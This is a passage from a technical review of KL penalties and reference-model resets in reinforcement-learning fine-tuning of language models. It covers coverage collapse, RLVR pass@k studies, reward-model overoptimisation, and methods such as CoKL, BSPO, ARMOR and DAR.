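where J* is the best possible reward, π_opt is an optimal policy and c is a constant. A tiny gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the ratio in the middle is moderate. During coverage collapse the ratio is enormous, so the gradient can almost vanish while the policy is still well short of the best reward.

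### Why a fixed anchor doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty towards the base model counteracts this by rewarding the policy for restoring a response that has become rarer than it was, but choosing β is difficult. The exact target for a fixed anchor falls short of the best reward by at most β log C_base. With a coverage of C_base = 6, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.01 or less requires a β of at most about 0.0056.

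Suppose the best response's probability has fallen from one in six to one in a million. With a coefficient of 0.0056, the penalty raises that response's modified reward by 0.0056 × log(167,000), or only 0.07 points, and the gradient multiplies this by the response's probability of one in a million. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their construction, where the penalty pushes back significantly only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

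With β = 1, the bonus would already be 0.69 points when the response had halved in frequency, early enough to matter. But the policy would then stay close to the base model. The target in the invented example gives the best response only 14.3% of the time and has an average reward of 0.725. An anchor weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is too weak to protect coverage on the way there, and one strong enough to protect coverage rules out the improvement. (The theorem covers large values of β only in a trivial sense, because with a strong fixed anchor the policy never gets within ε of the best reward.)

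### Resetting the reference

The proposed way out is to keep the penalty strong but move the anchor. Huang and colleagues call their version approximate policy mirror descent, after an optimisation method that takes each step from the current point and penalises distance from it. Starting with π_0 as the base model, each round has three steps:

1. Set the reference to the current policy, π_t.
2. Take as the target π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
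3. Train until the policy is close to this target, and call the result π_{t+1}.

Each round makes a modest improvement that is fairly easy to learn, and the improvements accumulate. In the invented example, exact rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of the best response from 10% to 14.3% after one round, 35% after ten and 97% after fifty.

Real training only approximates each target, and the errors could compound. The main theorem about resets limits the damage. Suppose there are T rounds, and each one ends with

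KL(π_{t+1} || target_t) ≤ 1 / ( 64 C_base T² log(eT) ).

Then the final policy's shortfall is at most β log(2C_base)/T. For at least a fraction 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)) of prompts, every policy during training also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did.

The conditions in these formulas are demanding. With a base coverage of 6 and β = 1, getting within 0.01 of the best reward takes 249 rounds, and each round must end within about six billionths of a nat of its target. The coverage guarantee then applies to at least 80% of prompts, and this share grows so slowly that reaching 95% would take about 10⁴³ rounds. The real share may be much higher, since the theorem gives only a lower bound, but it does not rule out coverage collapsing on a fifth of the prompts, and those could be the hard ones.

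The theorem applies to any kind of policy that meets the tolerance. Huang and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that an actual algorithm can meet it. In their main model, the network's features are frozen, training adjusts only one layer of weights on top of them, and the reward is a linear function of the same features. A strong penalty then limits how far any response's probability can move from the reference or the target during a round, so the gradient doesn't vanish while the policy is still far from the target. The number of gradient steps required grows like C_base/ε³ for a simplified PPO with resets, but can be exponential for REINFORCE with a fixed anchor.

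The difference matters mainly when ε is small. If every hidden constant and logarithm were one, both methods would need about a million steps at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, resets would need a billion steps and the fixed anchor nearly 10¹⁶. The paper compares the two directly on a modified version of the constructed problem, using exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps. With resets, the optimal response kept becoming more common and training avoided the plateau.

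Several training recipes already reset their reference. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers reset it periodically, and DeepSeekMath's developers reset it whenever they retrained the reward model. The recipes for Kimi K1.5 and K2 have no frozen reference. They fit β log[π(y)/π_t(y)] to each response's reward minus the average reward, which makes the current policy, π_t, the anchor without a separate penalty term.

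None of this shows that current recipes have the guarantee. They commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, whereas the theory requires solving each round accurately. The theory also treats a whole response as a single unit, but real training adjusts probabilities token by token.

### What RLVR models lose and gain

Most of the evidence on coverage in real language models comes from RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models by pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models often overtook them with many. Training must therefore have lowered the success rate on some questions, because raising it on every question would have raised pass@k at every k.

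Wu and colleagues, in the current version of *The Invisible Leash?*, look at which questions are involved. They drew up to 8,192 responses per question on mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks, and counted a question as solved if any response passed the check. (The OLMo comparison used 256.) They then matched each trained model with its starting model, question by question:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Share of earlier successes kept |
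|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 93% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 98% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 97% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 99% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 99% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 88% |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, and in the two comparisons left out of the table. Sampling luck can't explain this for most models, because a question whose success rate hadn't changed would be equally likely to count as a gain or a loss. For Phi-4 and OLMo, though, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

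The counts also depend on how many questions the starting model could already solve. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. ProRL lost 175 of the first group (6.8%) and gained 48 of the second (5.7%), so the rates are closer than the counts. The unsolved questions are presumably harder, and some may have no answer that the checker would accept.

The leg_counting task shows the pattern most clearly. With one attempt per question, ProRL solved 28% of the questions and its starting model solved 4%. ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and was still at 30% with 1,024. The starting model matched ProRL at 128 attempts and reached 40% at 1,024. So when ProRL can solve a question, it almost always does so within two attempts.

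Other evidence suggests that the lost solutions became less likely. Wu and colleagues measured how probable reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4 was under each model, using AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model had solved. The typical probability per token fell from about 59% under the starting model to 47% under ProRL. In a separate run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose standard recipe has no KL penalty, the number of lost questions also grew as training continued. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300.

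After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least as many questions as before on all six mathematics tests, whereas after DAPO on the same dataset it solved fewer on four of them. SFT uses supplied solutions, so the model doesn't have to find them first. But DAPO was often better when the model had only a few attempts, which is how most people use a model.

### The disagreement over ProRL

ProRL is an awkward case for both sides, because its developers reset the reference and claim that training expanded what the model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer than usual, using a KL penalty with periodic resets. They report that a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. In their view, RLVR only sharpens existing abilities in fields where the base model is already well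 trained, and can add new ones elsewhere. Four of them are also among the researchers behind *The Invisible Leash?*

The newer results partly support them. Of the 48 questions that ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On boxnet, a planning task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 49% of questions with 16,384 attempts per question, and the starting model solved 35%. On a graph-colouring task, the starting model never succeeded with one attempt, while ProRL succeeded 88% of the time with one attempt. But that gap nearly closed with more attempts, and the starting model reached 90% with 4,096.

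The two teams also scored answers differently. The starting model often gave its answer in a format that the standard checker rejected, while ProRL had trained on similar tasks and usually followed the format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats. Some of the expansion in the original ProRL results may therefore have come from learning to format answers correctly rather than from learning a new method of reasoning.

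*SAGE* makes a stronger claim than either team. It cites *The Invisible Leash?* for a theorem that a policy trained with a reverse KL penalty can't add any correct response to its empirical support that was outside the reference's. The current version of that paper doesn't contain the theorem, and it points out that exact reweighting can make rare solutions accessible. For example, at β = 0.1 the exact target raises a correct answer's probability from one in 10,000 to 69%. A claim like *SAGE*'s can only apply to training with limited samples, where a response that is never sampled can't earn a reward.

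*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares RLVR with training that rewards responses only for being likely under the base model, a form of sharpening that uses no information about correctness. With this sharpening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH-500 test peaked at 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%, partly because the likeliest responses tend to be very short. With RLVR, it finished at 66.9%. On harder competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model, RLVR beat every form of sharpening tested. A correctness signal therefore adds something that sharpening alone doesn't. But these are single-attempt results, so they can't show whether the models solved questions that had been out of reach.

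None of these studies isolates the effect of resets. ProRL combined them with changes to clipping and prompt selection, and Wu and colleagues compared whole recipes. Resets didn't prevent losses of coverage in ProRL, but nobody has shown whether the same recipe with a fixed reference would have lost more.

The coverage-collapse theorem doesn't directly explain the RLVR losses either. If a program scores each answer 0 or 1, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of a correct answer, so it can't rise while correct answers become rarer. The theorem's construction must therefore use rewards with more than two values. In RLVR, correct answers to one question could still become rarer because learning to solve another can interfere through the shared network weights, or because of noise from limited sampling.

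A learned reward model is closer to the theorem's setting, because its scores are graded and many decent responses usually score almost as well as the best one. The theorem may therefore apply better to RLHF than to the RLVR experiments that made loss of coverage a concern, although nobody has yet measured such a collapse in a full RLHF run.

### Resets with an imperfect reward model

In RLHF, the anchor is also meant to limit how far the policy can follow the reward model's mistakes. Resets remove that limit. If every round reaches its target exactly, each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after T rounds

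π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( T r(y)/β ),

where π_ref is the model used as the first reference. This is exactly the target for a single fixed anchor with coefficient β/T. The 249 rounds at β = 1 in the earlier calculation, for example, end where a fixed anchor with β = 0.004 would. Resets make that distant target easier to reach without changing what it is.

In the running example, where the reward model overrates the worthless response D, exact rounds at β = 1 from the SFT model give:

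| Rounds completed | Equivalent fixed β | Share of D | Average true reward | KL from that round's reference, nats | KL from the SFT model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.9% | 0.710 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 35% | 0.494 | 0.063 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 72% | 0.217 | 0.067 | 4.4 |

With a fixed reference at β = 1, D would have stayed at 0.2%, but it reaches 72% after ten rounds under the same apparently strong penalty when the reference is reset each round.

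The usual measurements would give little warning. The KL divergence in the training objective compares the policy with its latest reference, and in this example it never exceeds 0.08 nats. The sum over all ten rounds is about 0.3 nats, while the divergence from the SFT model is 4.4 nats. KL divergences don't add up like distances, so a series of small changes in the same direction can produce a total divergence much larger than their sum. A developer who resets the reference needs to keep the original SFT model and measure the divergence from it as well.

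With a fixed anchor, the total divergence can't exceed the range of the scores divided by β, which is 0.8 nats here at β = 1. Resetting the reference raises that limit by another 0.8 nats every round, so the number of rounds controls the policy's final distance from the SFT model as much as β does.

When the reward is wrong, the coverage guarantee can also apply to the wrong response. Here the faulty scores rank D highest, so the theorem guarantees that the policy can still produce D, but not that it can still produce C, which is actually the best response.

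Learning rare responses slowly can protect against errors in the reward model. On the first step from the SFT model, plain policy gradient raises C's score about eleven times as much as D's, because C is 99 times as common. Exact reweighting does not depend on frequency and favours D from the start. A method that is better at finding rare, high-scoring responses also finds more of the reward model's rare mistakes, so the case for resets is much stronger with a reliable checker than with a learned reward.

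If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the scores add up. With reward models r₁ to r_T, the exact endpoint is

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( [ r₁(y) + … + r_T(y) ] / β ),

which is the target for a fixed anchor at β/T using the average of all the reward models. Mistakes that differ from one model to the next partly cancel. Mistakes that they share, perhaps because the same labelers have the same blind spot, build up in every round.

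Suppose the first round of the running example uses the faulty scores at β = 0.1, and the developer then corrects every score, resets the reference and trains again at the same β. The policy now gives C 86% of the time, compared with 69% if the second round had kept the SFT model as its anchor. But it also gives D once in about 2,300 responses, compared with once in about three million with the SFT anchor.

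## Other ways to hold on to the reference distribution

The usual KL penalty discourages the policy from giving up wrong answers as well as good ones. It is estimated from the policy's own samples, so it can miss a good answer that has become rare. Researchers have tried changing what the penalty measures, adding the reference model's answers to the training data, and changing the anchor. Some developers have dropped the penalty.

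### Penalising only changes among correct answers

When a program can check answers, the KL divergence splits into three parts. Let Z be the policy's chance of answering correctly and Z_ref the reference's. Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution over correct answers alone, rescaled to sum to one, and π⁻ for its distribution over wrong answers. Then

KL(π_ref || π) = KL(Z_ref || Z) + Z_ref KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) KL(π_ref⁻ || π⁻),

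where KL(Z_ref || Z) compares only the chances of being right or wrong. This term pulls the policy's accuracy back towards the reference's, and the last term keeps the policy's mistakes similar to the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes both and penalises only KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺). The method is called correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL.

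In the earlier geometry problem, the reference gives an algebraic proof 30% of the time, a geometric proof 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The table adds a balanced policy to the narrowed and diluted ones. Divergences are in nats:

| | Balanced | Narrowed | Diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 95% | 3.5% |
| Algebraic to geometric proofs | 6 to 1 | 9,499 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
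| KL(π \|\| π_ref) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| KL(π_ref \|\| π) | 1.32 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| CoKL | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Under reverse KL, the penalty rises by only 0.15 nats when the policy almost stops producing the geometric proof. Most of the penalty comes from answering correctly more often. CoKL penalises only the loss of the proof. It does not penalise the diluted policy, whose accuracy has collapsed, so the reward has to keep accuracy up.

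With CoKL, the exact optimal policy always answers correctly and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, for any β. A full KL penalty reaches this policy only in the limit as β approaches zero. If the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 1, the optimal policy is right 23% of the time with a reverse KL penalty and 32% with a forward one. Unlike MARA, CoKL doesn't make rare methods as common as popular ones.

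Estimating the penalty starts with sampling several answers from the reference to each prompt in a chosen set and keeping the ones a checker marks correct. During training, one part of the gradient makes these stored answers more likely, and the other makes the policy's own correct answers less likely, which cancels the first part's effect on overall accuracy. Because the stored answers come from the reference, they can include a way of solving the problem that the policy no longer uses. The penalty requires extra sampling and gives no protection on prompts where the reference never succeeded.

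The main experiments trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, with a learned reward model scoring the chat responses. The anchor was the model after its mathematics training. Each cell below gives the mathematics score, then the chat score. The scores are scaled so that the anchor has 100 for mathematics and 0 for chat, and the model trained on chat without a penalty has 0 for mathematics and 100 for chat.

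| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL has the best average at every model size, but its lead over forward KL is small. The gap between the forward and reverse penalties is much larger, so most of the benefit probably comes from training on the reference's answers rather than from the finer choice of what to penalise. At 4 billion parameters, the reverse penalty caused more forgetting than no penalty.

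These scores are average accuracies, so they can't show whether the language models kept several methods for solving a problem. The evidence on that question comes from a small simulated task with a known list of correct actions. At similar accuracy, CoKL kept more of those actions likely enough to appear in 64 samples than the other penalties did.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting a threshold for graded scores and counting everything above it as correct. Choosing that threshold would be risky with a learned reward model. In the running example, suppose training also rewards only whether a response passes. With a threshold of 0.75, C and D pass, and the optimum gives C, the best response, 99% of the time. With a threshold of 1, only D, the worthless response, passes, and the optimum gives D every time.

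### Forbidding responses with too little support

A support constraint bans responses that are too rare in a dataset and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and can't try new actions. It can badly overestimate the value of an action that isn't in the record, which Fujimoto and colleagues (2018) call extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Their method, BCQ, excludes unseen actions by fitting a generative model to the record and sampling actions from it.

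Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ keeps the agent too close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour was nearly random, a policy that has to resemble it will be nearly random too, even if the record contains enough information to find a good policy. Their alternative, BEAR, aims for a looser rule:

π(a | s) = 0 whenever μ(a | s) < ε,

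where μ(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s under the policy that produced the record. A higher ε excludes more actions with unreliable value estimates, but it may also exclude the best action. Since μ is unknown, BEAR only approximates the rule, by comparing samples from the policy with recorded actions.

BEAR did better than BCQ when the data came from a mediocre policy. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several existing offline methods on data from a single policy, and they failed to outperform that policy.

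In the running example, suppose the SFT model is μ. Any ε above 0.1% and up to 9.9% bans D but allows C, so the best remaining policy always gives C and has a true reward of 1. With a KL penalty, the true reward reaches at most about 0.732. But at ε = 0.05% the policy always gives D, and at ε = 20% it can't give C. The constraint also doesn't preserve variety, because A and B disappear even though it allows them.

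*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to RLHF in a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Here μ is the distribution of text in the reward model's training comparisons, not the SFT model's distribution, which removes the mismatch described earlier between the anchor and the comparison data.

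BSPO's reward model keeps a language model's next-token output alongside the score. It learns from the comparison data to predict both the next token and which response is preferred. Keeping both outputs had almost no effect on the accuracy of the scores and added little computation.

During training, BSPO checks the predicted probability of each token the policy produces. If the probability is below a small threshold, BSPO sets the estimated value of continuing from that point to a fixed minimum. All other values are calculated as usual. PPO uses these estimates, so it learns to avoid the low-probability tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that with exact value estimates this procedure finds the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof counts any token with nonzero probability as supported. A language model gives every token nonzero probability, so in practice the result depends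 on the threshold.

They also tested whether the reward model is less reliable on responses that contain banned tokens. They paired responses from RLHF training with responses from the initial model, and used a larger "gold" reward model to label the better response in each pair. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the trained policy's response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1%, not far above chance, when it contained an unsupported one.

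In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The gold reward model, based on Llama3-8B, provided 30,000 comparison labels for the proxies and then scored the results. With most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward rose. With BSPO, both rewards kept rising at all three proxy sizes, and the final gold reward was the highest. The policy could also move further from the initial model in KL divergence before overoptimisation appeared.

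This is good evidence that KL distance from the SFT model is a poor measure of where a reward model works. However, the experiment doesn't include disagreements among real labelers, and BSPO can't correct errors on familiar text. New prompts are also a problem because they may have no response that resembles the training data. The token-by-token test is also weaker than a test of whole responses. With a 1% threshold, for example, a 48-token response could pass with a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶.

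Like χPO, BSPO mainly keeps the scores reliable and does not stop the policy from settling on one style. Its published algorithm includes an optional KL penalty towards the initial model, so a developer can use both methods.

### Adding the reference's answers to each batch

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead of the penalty. It addresses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where performance on new problems can fall even while the training reward rises. In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO and no KL penalty, and its score on the AIME24 mathematics competition peaked and then declined.

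To test whether a penalty would help, they restarted training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, and also used it as the reference. (Penalising distance from the original base model made performance fall quickly.) With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, performance still declined, but later. At β = 1, the model was stable but stopped improving.

After 100 further steps, the team compared the KL divergence in both directions. As β increased, KL(π || π_ref) fell sharply, while KL(π_ref || π) fell much more slowly and stayed far larger. The policy was producing text that was likely under the reference model, but many of the reference model's other responses had become rare.

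Huang and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL's tendency to settle on a few modes, which can't be the whole explanation. Their main runs put the k3 estimator in the loss, which on average applies forward KL, and the results were similar with an estimator that gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. Both estimators use only the policy's own samples.

ARMOR avoids this by adding one answer from the reference to each group of sampled answers. The program must have marked that answer correct. If the reference uses two methods in a ratio of 6 to 1, about one added answer in seven shows the rarer method, even if the policy no longer uses it. InstructGPT's pretraining mix also added text that the policy hadn't written, but ARMOR's additions are correct answers to the current problem.

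The second part of ARMOR changes the ratio that limits each update. DAPO compares a token's probability under the new policy, π, with its probability under the policy that generated the batch, π_old. ARMOR uses

( α π + (1 − α) π_ref ) / ( α π_old + (1 − α) π_ref ),

where α sets the weight of the policy in the mixture. Tokens that the reference considers likely can then change more in a single update. Suppose α = 0.8 and the usual limit is a 20% increase. If π_old gives a token 1% and the reference gives it 30%, the usual limit is 1.2%, but ARMOR allows 2.7%. The same rule lets the policy abandon the reference's common mistakes faster.

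The table gives average scores over AIME24, AIME25 and AMC, three sets of competition problems. QAE is another RLVR method.

| Starting checkpoint | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% → 45.8% | 60.5% → 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% → 44.8% | 56.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% → 54.3% | 70.6% → 72.2% |

The gains are substantial with DAPO and small with QAE, which also lost one or two points on tests of general knowledge. The team chose every checkpoint by its AIME24 score, so AIME25 is a fairer test. The gains on AIME25 were 2.9, 0.2 and 6.4 points, in the order of the table. Pass@16, which measures success within 16 attempts, rose much less than average accuracy but didn't fall.

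The best results required both the mixed ratio and the added answers. With the mixed ratio alone, performance improved and then collapsed. With the added answers alone, training stayed stable, but accuracy levelled off sooner. Resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps worked better than never resetting it.

ARMOR requires extra sampling from the reference, and it skips any problem for which the reference's samples contain no correct answer. The hardest problems therefore drop out until a later reference can solve them. ARMOR also needs a reliable checker, because with a learned reward model the "verified" answer would only be one with a high score.

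### Changing the anchor

A developer with several good SFT models can use all of them as references. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, give the exact solution. With weights w_i that sum to one,

Σ_i w_i KL(π || π_i) = KL(π || π_G) + a constant,

where π_G is proportional to the product of the π_i, each raised to the power w_i. So the penalties together act like one penalty towards a weighted geometric mean. With forward KL, they act like one penalty towards the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities.

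These two averages give very different results when the reference models disagree. Suppose one SFT model gives a response half the time, another gives it once in a million samples, and both divide the remaining probability in the same way. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives the response 0.1% of the time and the ordinary average gives it 25%. Reverse KL therefore mostly keeps responses that are likely under all the references, which can filter out one model's oddities but also its original answers. Forward KL keeps responses that are likely under any of them, including faulty ones.

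The paper is purely theoretical. Its guarantees assume that labelers compare responses drawn from the combined distribution, which is hard to arrange for a geometric mean of language models. Computing the reverse penalty is easier because it only requires averaging the log ratios, but every reference model has to process every response. Aminian and colleagues also mention averaging the weights of two separately trained SFT models and using the result as a single reference, which takes less compute but has no comparable theory.

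TR-DPO and WARP, two methods from 2024, update the reference during training. A slow update slows the policy's drift from the SFT model but doesn't limit how far it goes. Suppose the reference's log-probabilities move a tenth of the way towards the policy's after each round. With exact training, the policy still moves without limit towards the highest-scoring responses, at a tenth of the speed it would if the reference were reset to the policy after each round.

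He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep a permanent pull towards the SFT model, π_0, and add a pull towards the current policy, π_t. The penalty is

β [ α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) ],

which is the two-reference case above. The exact solution for each round is proportional to

π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) exp( r(y)/β ).

If this is repeated with a fixed reward and every round reaches its optimum, the policy approaches the target for a single SFT anchor with coefficient αβ. Full resets correspond to α = 0 and have no such limit. In the running example with β = 1, α = 0.5 keeps D below 0.5% however long training lasts. With α = 0.1, D reaches 14% after ten rounds and approaches 72% as training continues. The joint penalty can therefore let the policy move far from the SFT model in small steps, and αβ determines how far.

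The practical method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), is a form of weighted supervised fine-tuning. The current policy generates responses, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to

( π_0(y)/π_t(y) )^α exp( A(y)/β ),

where A is the response's score minus the average for its prompt. The first factor favours responses that have become rarer than they were under the SFT model, but only weakly when α is small. If a proof has fallen from 5% to one in a million, α = 0.1 multiplies its weight by about three, and the policy still has to produce the proof before this can help.

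DAR also caps the combined weight, and a cap of 20 worked best. Before computing the weight, the algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation in its batch. At β = 0.05, the setting He and colleagues used when they varied α, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average would reach the cap while the policy was still close to the SFT model. DAR then does little more than imitate above-average responses, and an extremely inflated score has only slightly more influence than a score just above average. This limit on influence may explain some of DAR's stability.

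He and colleagues tested DAR on three tasks, using a large language model as the source of rewards and GPT-4-Turbo to judge the results. DAR's responses beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the best of the other methods. Most of the gap came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness, the two were nearly equal. In a test with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR won 54.2% of comparisons with its starting model, while RLOO, the next best, won 52.3%.

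He and colleagues also report that DAR gets more reward for the same KL, but they measure KL differently for DAR than for the other methods. The other methods' KL is the distance from the SFT model. For DAR they use the weighted sum of the two divergences, and most of the weight can fall on the distance from the current policy, which is always nearby.

When the team lowered α, which sets the strength of the pull towards the SFT model, reward and response length both rose. At α = 0, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker. Even a small α was enough to prevent this.

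### Weakening or dropping the penalty

Whether developers keep the penalty depends largely on the kind of reward. DAPO has no KL penalty, and DeepSeek-R1's developers used β = 0.001, according to Huang and colleagues' ARMOR paper. If a correct answer earns one point, a divergence of 100 nats then lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. This small coefficient and the periodic resets described earlier make DeepSeek-R1's anchor much looser than the ones in the summarisation project.

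The usual reason for removing the penalty in RLVR is to let the policy explore further from its starting point. He and colleagues conclude from earlier research that whether to use the penalty depends on the task, and that developers can sometimes omit it when rewards are verifiable or when training controls response length directly. The decline that prompted ARMOR shows that there can still be reasons to use an anchor when training with a checker, although an ordinary KL penalty didn't prevent that decline either.

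Many reasoning recipes that keep the penalty put it in the loss instead of the reward, so that it doesn't discourage long answers. Two recipes with the same stated β may then anchor the policy quite differently, because of the gradient errors described earlier.

The case for keeping some pull towards the SFT model is stronger with learned rewards, and DAR's long, unfinished responses at α = 0 show one way that training can go wrong without it. Outsiders can't tell from published recipes whether the developers of closed models use a penalty, how strong it is, or which reference they use.
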